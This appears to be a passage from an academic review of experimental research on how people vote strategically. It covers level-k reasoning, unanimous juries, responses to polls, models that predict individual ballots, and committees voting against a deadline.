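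A modeller might not need to know each person's level, only the share of people at each level. These shares were fairly steady in the undercutting games, but in the guessing games the share at level 1 ranged from 37 to 71 per cent. The way researchers estimate levels may be part of the reason. A level-1 player thinks all of her opponent's guesses are equally likely, so missing her best guess by a fair distance lowers her average payoff only slightly. Researchers therefore usually count a wide range of guesses as level 1. Georganas and colleagues point out that if people guessed at random, this method would typically identify level 1 as the most common level. In games like these, the finding that most people take only a step or so of reasoning may therefore be partly an artefact.

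In defence of level-k models, Crawford and his co-authors argue that players should have to pass a test on best responses before the experiment starts, since people outside the laboratory usually understand how their payoffs arise. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had excluded anyone who failed such a test, whereas Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions and no test. When Georganas and colleagues reanalysed Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, they found that players were at the same level in two games 42 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent by chance. Levels were thus more stable among players who had passed the test, but still far from constant.

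This reply is partly persuasive for plurality voting, where nearly everyone understands how the votes decide the winner. But the test checked that players understood their own payoffs and also asked them to work out their opponent's best responses. The second task may have taught them to think about the opponent, and committee members don't usually get such training before a ballot.

Crawford also suggested that a level estimated from a single game contains a lot of error, and that combining several games would give a steadier estimate. Combining games in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data made the ranking of players nearly as stable as in the undercutting games, but it made no such difference in the new guessing games.

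A more basic reply is that a player's level need not be a fixed trait, since it depends partly on what the player believes about the others. Camerer and colleagues expected levels to vary between situations. A model that allows for this can still make useful predictions if the modeller can say in advance when levels will rise or fall. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which people's levels were more stable across games when they played against robots whose level they knew. This suggests that some of the instability comes from changing beliefs about human opponents.

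Wang and colleagues also suspect that choices alone are a poor measure of depth. Their 72 participants played both the guessing game and a rearranged 11–20 game, in which a row of boxes ran from 19 on the left down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other team's. Choices in the two games were unrelated (correlation −0.02). The levels that the research assistants read from the messages had a correlation of 0.26 or 0.27 between the two games, depending on whether they used the lowest or the highest estimate. Those correlations are weak, and with so few people they could be chance (p = 0.096 and 0.055).

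The arrangement of the boxes seems to have greatly affected how people reasoned. With the rearranged boxes, the messages of 34 people showed no steps of reasoning by the lowest estimate, and nobody's showed more than two. When the same people played with the boxes in the usual order, from 11 to 20, only 16 showed no steps and 11 showed three or more. They had more practice by then, because the usual order always came last. Even so, it would be risky to apply a level of reasoning measured in this game to voting.

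Private information makes the transfer harder still. In an experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, 60 students tried to choose numbers close to both an unknown value and either the average of the others' choices or half that average. Each student saw two clues to the unknown value. Both clues were public in some sessions, and one was private in others. When matching the others carried 95 per cent of the weight, 86 to 91 per cent of students closely followed one of the levels of reasoning if both clues were public, but only 19 to 21 per cent did if one was private. When matching the others carried 15 per cent of the weight, fewer than 8 per cent followed any level in any session.

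The private clues also made students less consistent. Those who began by following a level often abandoned it or dropped to a lower one, whereas students with public clues and a strong reason to match the others kept to their level or moved up.

A voter who mainly wants to express her opinion has little reason to predict the other ballots, much like the students who gained little from matching the others. The levels of reasoning found in guessing games should apply best to a committee whose members have told each other their full rankings and care mostly about who wins.

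## Levels of reasoning measured in voting experiments

When levels of reasoning are estimated from votes, they don't have to be borrowed from another game. But votes reveal little about how people reason, because an election offers few choices. In a plurality election with three candidates, a voter has only three possible ballots, and she rarely has a reason to vote for her last choice. Several levels of reasoning therefore lead to the same ballot, as they do in the seven-member hiring committee.

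Most experimenters count how often people cast the ballot that a voter at a given level of reasoning would cast. A few have also collected people's reasons, which can lead to quite different conclusions.

### Plurality, approval voting and the Borda count

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, used a level-k model to compare how people vote under plurality, approval voting (a voter approves as many candidates as she likes) and the Borda count (a voter ranks the candidates and gives more points to those she ranks higher). The voters were students at New York University, according to *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020).

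Voters cast both best responses and sincere votes most often under plurality. Under the Borda count, they departed furthest from their sincere ballots but didn't find the best response. Approval voting fell between the two on both measures.

Smaal's example of four friends choosing a holiday shows how plurality can do better than the Borda count at producing ballots that are both sincere and best responses. Under plurality, Austria gets two votes, and the Bahamas and China get one each. Carol and Dave both rank Austria last, but if either switches to the other's favourite, the result is a two-all tie, which Austria wins because ties are broken alphabetically. Nobody gains by changing their vote, so all four sincere ballots are best responses. Smaal's friends used the Borda count, and China won if Alice and Bob both moved the Bahamas down. Alice's and Bob's ballots were then neither sincere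 nor best responses, since either of them would have done better by voting sincerely.

A plurality voter has a reason to abandon her favourite only if her vote could elect someone else she prefers to the likely winner. Under the Borda count, a voter whose favourite is in contention may still want to rank a close rival lower than she sincerely would. With three candidates she also has six possible rankings, and the best one depends on how the others vote.

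Bassi calls plurality voters the most sophisticated, in the sense that they best respond most often. But someone who votes for her favourite without thinking also counts as best responding whenever that vote is the best response. The result is better evidence that the best response is easy to find under plurality than that people reason deeply under it. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reaches a compatible conclusion from other laboratory elections: people vote strategically when the calculation is manageable, and otherwise follow simple rules or vote sincerely.

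### Money and missing information

Bassi and Williams (2014), in *Examining Monotonicity and Saliency Using Level-k Reasoning in a Voting Game*, looked at whether people reason further when they earn more or when the problem is simpler. They recruited 75 undergraduates, who voted in groups of five for either green or red. In each round a computer assigned every student a colour. A student wanted her own colour to win, but she also earned more by voting for the winner. A green student earned these multiples of a base amount:

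| | Green wins | Red wins |
|---|---|---|
| She votes green | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| She votes red | 0 | 1 |

The base amount was either standard for such experiments or double that. In some rounds the students received a flat fee instead.

In some rounds, each student knew the colours of the other four. A level-0 student votes for her own colour. A level-1 student expects the others to do that, so if her colour is in the minority, she votes for the other one. A level-2 student expects the minority to switch, which makes the majority's colour even more likely to win. She therefore votes the same way as a level-1 student, and so does everyone at a higher level.

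In other rounds, each student knew only two other students' colours. The table shows the percentage of votes that matched the ballot the higher levels settle on.

| Pay | Knows all four colours | Knows two colours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Standard | 96.9 | 76.3 |
| Double | 98.8 | 86.9 |

With full information, standard pay was enough, and doubling it made no significant difference. With partial information, each increase in pay helped, as one would expect from Alaoui and Penta's model.

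However, the percentages overstate how much the students reasoned. At least three of the five students in each group belonged to the majority, and for them the level-1 ballot was also the sincere one. If everyone had voted for their own colour, between 60 and 80 per cent of the votes would have matched with full information, so the 77.5 per cent for the flat fee is not evidence of reasoning. The paid students clearly reasoned. The minority always cast at least a fifth of the votes, so a match of 96.9 per cent means that at least 84 per cent of minority votes went to the other colour.

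With partial information, always voting for one's own colour would match in 70 to 80 per cent of cases on average. Students on the flat fee did worse than that, those on standard pay did about as well, and only those on double pay did clearly better.

In the case Bassi and Williams regard as the hardest, a green student learns that two of the others are red and thinks each of the remaining two is equally likely to be green or red. They calculate that a level-1 student expects 0.75 from either vote, so she needs a second step of reasoning to see that she should vote red. In this case 58 per cent of votes matched, compared with 80 per cent when the student saw one member of each colour and 87 per cent when she saw two of her own colour.

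But the calculation leaves out the effect of her own vote. If the two unknown members are both green, the other four split evenly and her vote decides the result. Voting red would then make red win and earn her 1, not the 0 used in the calculation. With this correction, voting red is worth 1 and voting green 0.75, so she should switch at level 1. The 58 per cent is therefore not evidence that people stop after one step. Some students may have voted sincerely, and others may have overlooked that their own vote could decide the result.

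The experiment cannot distinguish myopic voters from farsighted ones, because with full information everyone above level 0 casts the same ballot. Its payoffs are also unusual for a committee, where members don't normally lose anything by backing the losing candidate, although a junior member hoping to please the new boss might.

### Juries that must be unanimous

Successive levels of reasoning lead to different votes more often when a jury must be unanimous to convict. In 1998 Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that this rule can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. A juror whose own evidence suggests innocence can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, their evidence probably points to guilt, so she may have good reason to vote to convict too.

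*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with juries of three and six. Under unanimity, as predicted, many jurors voted to convict against their own evidence, 36 per cent in juries of three and 48 per cent in juries of six. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. The paper explains both results with an equilibrium model in which jurors make mistakes but make costly ones less often.

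Çelebi and Penczynski (2023), in *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, offer an explanation based on levels of reasoning. In their experiment, an urn is equally likely to be red (guilty) or blue (innocent). Each juror sees one ball from the urn, which matches the urn's colour two times in three. Jurors then vote red or blue, and the verdict is red only if everyone votes red. Each juror earns €2 for a correct verdict and €0.20 for a wrong one, so both kinds of mistake cost the same.

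A level-0 juror ignores her ball. A level-1 juror expects the others to ignore theirs, so she thinks their votes contain no information about the urn. She votes for the colour of her own ball because it is her only evidence.

A level-2 juror expects the others to vote for the colours of their balls. Suppose she is on a jury of three and has a blue ball. If either of the others also has a blue ball, the verdict will be blue whatever she does, so her vote matters only if both have red balls. In that case the urn is red with probability 2/3, and she should vote red. On a jury of six, her vote matters only if the other five all have red balls, and the probability rises to 16/17. She therefore votes red whatever ball she sees.

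A level-3 juror expects everyone else to vote red whatever the colour of their ball. She would again learn nothing from their votes, so she votes for the colour of her own ball. The pattern then repeats, with jurors at odd levels voting for the colour of their ball and jurors at even levels always voting red.

If a juror sees a blue ball and votes blue, she may be at level 1, 3 or 5. If she votes red instead, she may be at level 2 or 4, or at level 0 and happened to pick red. After a red ball, jurors at every level above 0 vote red, so we can infer almost nothing about a juror's level from her vote.

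### Reading levels from messages

To find out how jurors reasoned, Çelebi and Penczynski used Burchardi and Penczynski's method of having team-mates exchange messages. A team of two played each juror. Both team-mates saw the same ball, and each sent the other a suggested vote and a message justifying it. The 96 participants were students at the University of Mannheim, and 45 per cent of them had some training in game theory.

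Two research assistants assigned each message to a level. Level-1 messages typically said that the urn was more likely to be the colour of the ball. Level-2 messages argued that voting red was harmless, since the verdict would be blue anyway if anyone else voted blue. In one level-3 message, a juror with a blue ball worried that other teams would reason this way and all vote red, so she proposed voting blue. Levels 1 and 3 lead to the same vote, but their arguments are easy to tell apart.

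The table gives the percentage of classified messages at each level.

| Level | Vote | Juries of three | Juries of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the ball | 14 | 28 |
| 1 | Follows the ball | 52 | 45 |
| 2 | Always red | 32 | 27 |
| 3 | Follows the ball | 3 | 0 |

Jurors voted much as their levels predicted. After a blue ball, level-1 jurors voted red between 3 and 9 per cent of the time, and level-2 jurors between 91 and 100 per cent. This agreement is partly a result of how jurors were classified, because in many of the messages used to assign levels, jurors named the vote they were arguing for.

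The shares are also uncertain because jurors wrote nothing in 215 of their 744 decisions, and the research assistants agreed on the level of only 493 messages. Jurors with no argument were presumably more likely to write nothing, so the true share at level 0 may be higher.

Even so, without the messages, Çelebi and Penczynski would have overestimated level-2 reasoning. When balls went back into the urn after each draw, jurors on juries of three voted red after a blue ball 32 per cent of the time. Judged by the votes alone, all of these would look like level-2 reasoning. Once the researchers used the messages to remove level-0 votes and mistakes by level-1 jurors, the figure fell to 20 per cent. On juries of six it fell from 36 to 22 per cent.

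Jurors reasoned further when the problem was easier. In some rounds the balls did not go back into the urn, so a red urn always gave a jury of three exactly two red balls and one blue. A juror with a blue ball could then be certain that the urn was red if the other two both had red balls. Across both jury sizes, 36 per cent of messages were at level 2 in these rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the balls went back. Jurors who played the easier version first also reasoned further in the harder one, so practice seemed to help.

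Discussion also raised the level of reasoning. When team-mates suggested different votes, jurors changed theirs in 18 of the 34 cases where their partner had reasoned further, and in 9 of the 32 cases where they had reasoned further themselves. A committee that talks before it votes may therefore act on deeper reasoning than most of its members would manage alone.

Honest voting is level 1 for Çelebi and Penczynski, whose level-0 jurors ignore their evidence, but level 0 for Elkind and colleagues. On Elkind and colleagues' scale, about half of the jurors were honest voters at level 0, and 29 per cent best responded to honest votes, which is the closest thing in this game to a myopic best response. Only 2 per cent anticipated that others would do the same. If this holds in other votes, a model of myopic voters will be wrong mostly because people reason less than it assumes, and hardly ever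 because they look further ahead.

### Levels and wrong verdicts

Çelebi and Penczynski used the average votes in each version of the game to calculate how often juries would reach the wrong verdict. The table shows these error rates, in per cent, for balls that went back into the urn, alongside the equilibrium prediction and the rates from the earlier experiment.

| | Equilibrium | Çelebi and Penczynski | Guarnaschelli and colleagues |
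|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent convicted, jury of three | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Innocent convicted, jury of six | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Guilty acquitted, jury of three | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Guilty acquitted, jury of six | 52 | 86 | 73 |

In equilibrium, jurors on larger juries are more willing to vote red, to convict, because each extra juror could block a conviction. The share voting red after a blue ball should rise from 32 per cent on juries of three to 66 per cent on juries of six. A juror at a given level of reasoning, however, votes the same way whatever the size of the jury. The actual share rose only from 32 to 36 per cent, so larger juries acquitted nearly everyone, guilty or not.

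In Çelebi and Penczynski's figures, level-1 jurors become less common on larger juries and level-0 jurors more common, although the two attribute the change in verdicts to a larger share of level-1 jurors. The shift in levels has little effect on the verdicts. If jurors on juries of six had voted as those on juries of three did, the larger juries would still have acquitted 82 per cent of guilty defendants and convicted 2 per cent of innocent ones. The errors come from jurors' failure to adjust their votes to the size of the jury, and that failure is good evidence that they reason in levels rather than play the equilibrium.

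A mixture of levels still does better than any single level. Six level-1 jurors would convict a guilty defendant only 9 per cent of the time, because all six would need to see a red ball. Six level-2 jurors would convict every defendant. Çelebi and Penczynski calculate that the best jury of six has about a third of its jurors at level 1 and two-thirds at level 2. A hiring committee with mixed levels can likewise reach a result that one with a single level cannot.

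### When the other votes hold no surprises

A level-2 juror has to predict how the others will vote and then work out what must be true if her own vote decides the verdict. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) removed the first task by telling people exactly how the others would behave.

In the experiment, each New York University student voted alongside two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. The student knew how many balls were red but didn't see the one drawn. The computers saw it and followed a rule that the student knew. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and otherwise red. The student earned $2 if the majority named the right colour.

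She should vote blue every time, even if nine of the ten balls are red. When the ball is red, both computers vote red and the majority is right whatever she does. When the ball is blue, the computers may disagree, and then her vote decides the result. For example, suppose the jar holds seven red balls and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. She wins 77.5 per cent of the time if she votes red and 92.5 per cent if she votes blue. In some rounds Esponda and Vespa swapped the colours, so that nobody could succeed by always voting for the same one.

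*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) reports the figures from the final version of the experiment, which appeared in 2014. After 45 rounds without feedback, only 22 per cent of students were voting correctly. With detailed feedback after each round, the share rose to 50 per cent. Another group saw the computers' votes before voting, and 76 per cent of that group voted correctly when the computers disagreed.

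Voting last did not teach people to solve the original problem. After 93 rounds in which they knew the computers' votes, students advised someone who would have to vote without knowing them. In the 2012 version, only 21 per cent gave the right advice in all three cases they considered. Low stakes don't explain the failures, because students who voted last could see how rarely the computers disagreed, and most still voted correctly when they did.

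Hints did little to improve students' voting. Among those who voted at the same time as the computers, 76 were still voting incorrectly when Esponda and Vespa asked them what colour the ball must be if the computers disagreed. Half answered correctly, but only one then began to vote correctly. A full written explanation worked better, although many students still made mistakes afterwards when the colours were reversed.

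Of the 79 students who had not found the answer by round 40, 67 voted for the more common colour in the jar, voted for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or mixed these two rules. Someone who copies the likely majority may vote against her own evidence without having thought about when her vote matters. Esponda and Vespa raise the same doubt about juries, where a juror might vote to convict after seeing evidence of innocence because she doesn't want to be the one person who lets the defendant go.

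The doubt extends to some of Çelebi and Penczynski's level-2 messages. In the examples they print, the writers point out that voting red is harmless if anyone else votes blue, but they don't add that if nobody else votes blue, the others must have seen red balls. They may have stopped halfway through the argument and still reached the right vote.

In another version, the computers' votes had nothing to do with the colour of the ball. The student won if at least one of the three votes named the right colour, and the computers' rules ensured that at least one of them always voted red. The student could therefore guarantee a win by voting blue. About 64 per cent of students still hadn't worked this out by round 40. So the difficulty isn't confined to juries or to votes in which other people have private evidence.

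### A limit that levels do not measure

The failure that Esponda and Vespa found is a separate limit from a low level of reasoning. Each student knew the rule the computers followed, and the computers had no expectations about her. She only had to find her best response to their rule, which is a single step in level-k terms. Most students failed at that step when they had to imagine the other votes, but most succeeded when they could see them.

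Standard equilibrium theory cannot explain the difference, because it predicts the same choice whether a voter sees the computers' votes or has to consider every possible pair of them. Cursed equilibrium, an established alternative, assumes that people overlook how others' actions depend on what they know, but it also predicts the same choice in both cases. Cohen and Li therefore modify it so that people draw conclusions from events they have observed but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) brings together experiments on auctions, asset prices and public goods in which people likewise choose better after seeing the relevant fact.

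Esponda and Vespa's students did well once they could see the votes, and a committee member might do the same after hearing the tally. To look further ahead, an Ames supporter has to imagine a Burke supporter switching before anyone has switched, and people who neglect events they have to imagine may well leave that out. This is a better argument for the claim that shallow reasoning amounts to responding to the votes as they stand, which is one of the weakest steps in the case for modelling voters as myopic.

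The argument is still indirect. Esponda and Vespa's students had to infer the colour of a ball, whereas a farsighted committee member has to predict a colleague's reaction, and someone could be bad at the first and good at the second. The students who voted last had no reactions to predict, because nobody voted after them. The argument also depends on voters seeing a tally. In a single secret ballot there is none, and when the students voted without seeing the other votes or getting feedback, nearly four in five failed to find their best response to a rule they already knew.

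## How people respond to polls and to each other's votes

A published tally lets voters see the other ballots before choosing their own, which most of Esponda and Vespa's students could not do. A myopic voter who sees a tally should change her vote if that immediately gets her a better winner, and otherwise keep it. Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, tested whether people do this. They recruited more than 300 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and had them play over 2,500 voting games. In some games a person voted once after seeing a poll, and in others a small group voted in rounds.

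Every game used the plurality rule and had three candidates, the colours red, grey and blue. A computer gave each player a ranking of the colours, and the player's pay depended on which one won. The researchers therefore knew everyone's true preferences, which is rarely possible in real elections.

### Voting once after a poll

In the poll games, 134 people cast 2,379 votes in electorates of 103, 1,009 or 10,007. A player earned ten cents if her favourite won, five if her second choice did and nothing if her last choice did. A computer cast all the other votes, drawing each one at random in proportion to the poll, so the poll was a good but inexact guide to the result.

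A few players seemed to vote at random. They chose their last choice at least a fifth of the time, although this could never earn them more. Another group always voted for their favourite. Tal and colleagues set both groups aside and concentrated on the remaining players, who were by far the largest group. With 1,009 voters, these players voted as follows:

| Favourite's place in the poll | Most common vote |
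|---|---|
| First | Favourite, 92% |
| Second | Favourite, 70% |
| Last, with the second choice leading | Second choice, 73% |
| Last, with the last choice leading | Second choice, 64% |

Overall, between 65 and 70 per cent compromised on their second choice when their favourite was last. Strictly speaking, these compromises were not myopic best responses. With 1,009 voters, the poll leader was always at least ten votes ahead, so a player who took the poll as exact would have seen that her vote could not change the winner and that she had no reason to leave her favourite. The players who compromised either allowed for error in the poll, as in the local dominance model, or followed a simple rule such as abandoning whoever was last.

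They had almost no financial reason to do either. A player's ballot could affect the result only if the other votes left the top two candidates tied or one vote apart. In an electorate of 1,009, switching raised a player's expected earnings by less than a tenth of a cent, even in the polls that most favoured compromise. Tal and colleagues note that players' votes hardly affected their earnings, as in most large elections.

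Players also tended to vote for the leader of the poll. When their favourite was second, a substantial minority voted for a leader they liked less, which lowered their expected earnings. Players knew exactly what each candidate was worth to them, which rules out the common explanation that people herd because they are unsure how good a candidate is and treat popularity as a sign of quality. Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader, like voting for one's favourite, is easy because it takes no thought.

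Players responded much more to the candidates' order in the poll than to the gaps between them. The smallest electorate was the only one in which players clearly compromised more when their favourite was further behind. A voter working out her chance of changing the result would pay close attention to the gaps.

The extended version of the study, *Strategic voting in the lab* (Meir, Gal and Tal, 2020), reports that the largest group of voters both compromises and tends to favour the poll leader. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) gives approximate sizes for the groups in a larger set of 595 players from the same project. About 10 to 15 per cent always voted for their favourite. About 40 per cent often compromised when their favourite was last, and about half did so and also tended to vote for their second choice when it led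 the poll. Between 5 and 10 per cent repeatedly voted for a candidate who was both less popular and less valuable to them than another.

These games show that most people respond to a poll, but they don't show whether people ignore how others will react. A computer cast the other votes without reacting to anything, so a farsighted player had no reactions to anticipate.

In a real election, everyone can react to the same poll. For *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?* (2022), Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues ran laboratory elections with 375 participants. In some sessions, they showed voters only polls in which one particular candidate had the largest share. That candidate won more often than in sessions with unbiased polls, and still did so after eighteen elections. They attribute this to the polls' effect on the vote shares that voters expected, which would mean that voters kept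 trusting the polls despite many chances to compare them with results. But a voter who saw through the bias might also have moved towards the favoured candidate because she expected others to believe the poll.

### Voting in rounds

The repeated games of Tal and colleagues are closer to the hiring committee. Groups of three, five or seven people started from sincere ballots and took turns choosing whether to change their votes. They could see who was voting for whom, but not what the others preferred. A game ended after two full rounds without a change, or at a limit of between five and ten rounds that the players did not know in advance. Players earned money only from the final result: 20 cents if their favourite won, ten for their second choice and nothing for their last.

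Some players again voted at random or always voted for their favourite. The others kept their vote more than 90 per cent of the time when keeping it was the myopic best response. When the myopic best response was to change their vote, about 35 per cent of them kept it and nearly all the rest switched to the best response. These figures are for groups of five, and Tal and colleagues found similar patterns in groups of three and seven.

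The figure of 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never looked at the tally would have scored 100 per cent. The contrast between the two situations is more informative: players changed their vote less than a tenth of the time when they had nothing to gain immediately, and about two-thirds of the time when they did. Once Tal and colleagues took account of what each player could gain at that moment, players whose favourite had been winning at the start behaved the same as those whose favourite had been losing. This is the most direct evidence that many people respond to the votes as they stand.

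A model in which every voter takes every chance to get a better winner immediately would often be wrong. If random voters and those who always vote for their favourite together made up 15 to 25 per cent of players, as in the poll data that Fairstein and colleagues describe, then players took only about half of all such chances.

Some players who kept their vote may have been looking ahead. A player in the position of an Ames supporter could have been waiting for one of Burke's supporters to move first. But players didn't know each other's preferences, so they had little basis for predicting who would move, and waiting was risky because the game could end without warning. Others may have kept their vote out of loyalty to their favourite, or because they weren't paying attention.

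Players also sometimes changed their vote when a myopic voter would have kept hers. They did so on fewer than one in ten such turns, but these turns were so common that they accounted for nearly a third of all moves to a less-liked candidate. Tal and colleagues think more sophisticated reasoning may explain these moves. For instance, a player might back her second choice early in the hope that others would follow, which a myopic voter never does. But some of the moves could instead be the drift towards the leader that appeared in the poll games.

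Most games settled quickly:

| Group size | Games that settled | Settled games that ended in a Nash equilibrium | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 89% | 98% | 3.4 |
| 7 | 75% | 97% | 4.2 |

Groups nearly always stopped where a group of myopic voters could have stopped, even though their members often departed from the myopic response. This is only modest support for the myopic model, because plurality games have so many equilibria. The candidate who led at the start won about half of the games.

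The players who always voted for their favourite earned about as much, on average, as those who responded to the tally, so they had little reason to learn to do anything else. Best responding was more profitable in an experiment by Bitan and others, which Tal and colleagues describe. People in that experiment repeatedly ranked the candidates and knew each other's preferences. They learned to vote strategically over time, but still earned less than computer agents that used best-response methods.

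### Predicting individual ballots

A more demanding test is to predict which candidate a particular person will choose in a poll she hasn't yet seen. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) compared several models this way in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*. Like Wright and Leyton-Brown, they fitted each model to some choices and tested it on others, but they fitted it separately to each person.

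In one of the models, the voter considers only the candidates at the top of the poll and votes for the one she likes best. For one person this might mean the top two, and for another all three. Another model, which political scientists call the calculus of voting, treats the voter as maximising her expected payoff. If P(x, y) is the probability that a vote for y lets y catch or beat x, she chooses the y with the largest total of

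P(x, y) × [u(y) − u(x)], summed over every other candidate x,

where u is what she earns if that candidate wins. This is a best response to an uncertain poll. Fairstein and colleagues let each player over- or underestimate how likely her vote was to matter. They also tested local dominance, in its original form and in a version where a voter who thinks only one candidate can win votes for that candidate.

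Their own model is the attainability-utility rule. A voter gives each candidate c the score

[ε + u(c)]^α × A(c)^(2−α)

and votes for the candidate with the highest score. A(c) is the candidate's attainability, a rough impression of how well the candidate is doing:

A(c) = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan[β × (s(c) − 1/m)].

Here s(c) is the candidate's share of the poll, m is the number of candidates, and ε is a very small number that stops a payoff of zero from causing problems. The parameter α, between 0 and 2, sets how much the voter cares about her payoff compared with the poll. At 2 she always votes for her favourite, and at 0 she always votes for the poll leader. A higher β makes small differences in the poll matter more to her.

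For example, suppose a voter with α = 0.5 and β = 10 earns ten cents if her favourite wins, five if her second choice wins and nothing if her last choice wins. The table shows her scores in three polls. Her last choice always scores close to zero.

| Poll shares: favourite, second choice, last choice | Score for favourite | Score for second choice | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, 33%, 29% | 1.62 | 0.77 | Favourite |
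| 33%, 38%, 29% | 1.08 | 1.14 | Second choice |
| 28%, 34%, 38% | 0.64 | 0.84 | Second choice |

In the bottom row she compromises because her favourite is last. In the middle row her favourite is second, and she switches to the leader. The same rule produces both habits that Tal and colleagues found, and she never has to consider whether her vote could change the result.

Fairstein and colleagues collected more than 14,000 new votes from about 520 people and added the poll votes from Tal and colleagues' project. They also used the votes of 144 people from Tyszler and Schram's *Information and strategic voting* (2015), who voted against each other in groups of twelve. They fitted the models to nine-tenths of each person's votes and predicted the rest.

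The attainability-utility rule made the fewest errors in all four sets of data, although on Tyszler and Schram's data it was not significantly better than a simpler version with α fixed at 1. The version of local dominance that allows for drift towards the leader came second overall. The calculus of voting and the original version of local dominance, which do not allow for this drift, did much worse. In the 2018 paper by Fairstein and colleagues, for example, when the poll showed the voter's favourite second and their second choice leading, the attainability-utility rule scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the calculus of voting and the original local dominance each scored 0.39. When the favourite was leading, all the models scored about 0.90.

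In 2019 they also compared the rule with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The random forest learned from everyone's votes, while the rule used only each person's own. The rule was nearly as accurate overall, and more accurate for about 100 of the 335 people in the largest new data set. When the random forest was trained on only one person's votes, its errors rose sharply.

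How well the rule predicted depended on the person. It was wrong less than 18 per cent of the time for people who never voted for a candidate who was both less popular and less valuable to them than another. It was wrong almost half the time for people who did this more than twice. It also depended on the poll:

| Order in the poll | Wrong predictions, across the four data sets |
|---|---|
| Favourite first | 5–11% |
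| Favourite second | 20–34% |
| Favourite last, second choice first | 23–30% |
| Favourite last, last choice first | 36–47% |

The rule was therefore least accurate when a voter had the most reason to think strategically. The other models were also least accurate in this situation, where each of the three candidates was a common choice among players.

Best-response models did badly here because they assume voters calculate more than they do. Fairstein and colleagues conclude that people judge each candidate separately and use the poll instead of working out probabilities. This supports modelling voters as myopic, but not the usual assumption that myopic voters make best responses.

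The conclusion about looking ahead still rests mostly on games in which a computer cast the other votes. In Tyszler and Schram's games, the other voters were real people, and players could have anticipated their votes. But in most of those rounds players belonged to the majority and had an obvious choice, so their votes are little evidence of whether they anticipated others' votes. Tyszler and Schram explain their results with an equilibrium model in which voters make mistakes. So a simple rule can predict individual votes while a model of more sophisticated voters fits the totals.

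### Voting against a deadline

In the deadline model of Bannikova and colleagues, a committee must reach a large majority or unanimity before time runs out. If it fails, everyone gets the outcome they like least, such as not hiring anybody. Members begin by voting sincerely. In each round, members who want to change their votes apply to do so, and a secretary picks one of them at random.

Members consider which candidates can still win in the time left. If a candidate has s votes and needs σ, and t more changes are possible, the candidate can still win if

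σ − s ≤ t.

Each member wants her vote to keep alive the best candidate she can. Suppose a committee of three must agree unanimously and has time for two changes. The members rank the candidates as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | Burke | Cole |
| 2 | Burke | Cole | Ames |
| 3 | Cole | Ames | Burke |

Each candidate starts with one vote and needs two more. If nobody changes in the next round, only one change will be left and no candidate can win. All three members therefore apply to move to their second choice. If the secretary picks member 1, Burke has two votes with one change left. Member 3 then moves to Burke, her last choice among the candidates, because she would rather hire him than nobody.

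A strictly myopic voter would have no reason to make the first of these moves. If the other two ballots stayed the same, Burke would have two votes and nobody would get the job. Member 1 moves because she knows someone else could change their vote later. The paper describes its voters as myopic, but its list of related work compares the model to "non-myopic games based on local-dominance". The voters look slightly beyond the current tally, because they count the votes a candidate could still gain.

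But they do not ask who would cast those votes, and a farsighted member might act differently. If all three members apply, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting the job. If member 1 doesn't apply, the secretary picks one of the other two. Member 2 would move to Cole and member 3 would move to Ames, and the last member would have to go along. Member 1 would then have an even chance of getting her first or third choice. So she should not apply if she rates Burke less than halfway between Cole and Ames. The members in the model always apply, whatever they think of Burke.

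Bannikova and colleagues describe two kinds of voters. Lazy voters switch votes only if this keeps a better candidate in the running. Proactive voters also switch to give more votes to the best candidate who can still win. For example, suppose five people must agree unanimously, and Ames and Burke have two votes each while Cole has one. Only three vote changes will be left after the next round, so Cole would then be out of the running, while Ames and Burke could both still win. Cole's supporter, who prefers Burke to Ames, keeps her vote if she is lazy and switches to Burke immediately if she is proactive.

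In simulations, lazy and proactive voters needed the same amount of time to be sure of reaching agreement, but proactive voters changed their votes more often. With ten voters and preferences from one real survey, proactive voters made an average of 5.7 changes, compared with 3.6 for lazy voters. Bannikova and colleagues therefore programmed the bots in their study with real people to vote lazily.

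In that study, 72 undergraduates played in groups of eight that had to choose a winner unanimously. They earned points towards their course grade according to how much they liked the winner, and none if the group failed to agree. They didn't know whether any of the other players were bots.

| Players in each game | Games | Games that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Eight students | 120 | 105 (88%) |
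| Six students and two bots | 144 | 137 (95%) |
| Eight bots | 1,250 | 1,250 (100%) |

Students failed to reach agreement more often than bots did, but when they agreed, they did so sooner. Bots put off compromising until it was necessary. Bots also earned more points on average, and adding two of them to a group of students raised the average for everyone.

Some of the students' failures came from moves that are hard to justify, such as switching to a candidate who was less popular than another and whom the student also liked less. But even without such moves, 11 per cent of the games with only students ended without agreement. In those games, some students must have refused to move when the group needed them to. Bannikova and colleagues did not record such refusals as irrational, so the study doesn't show how common they were.

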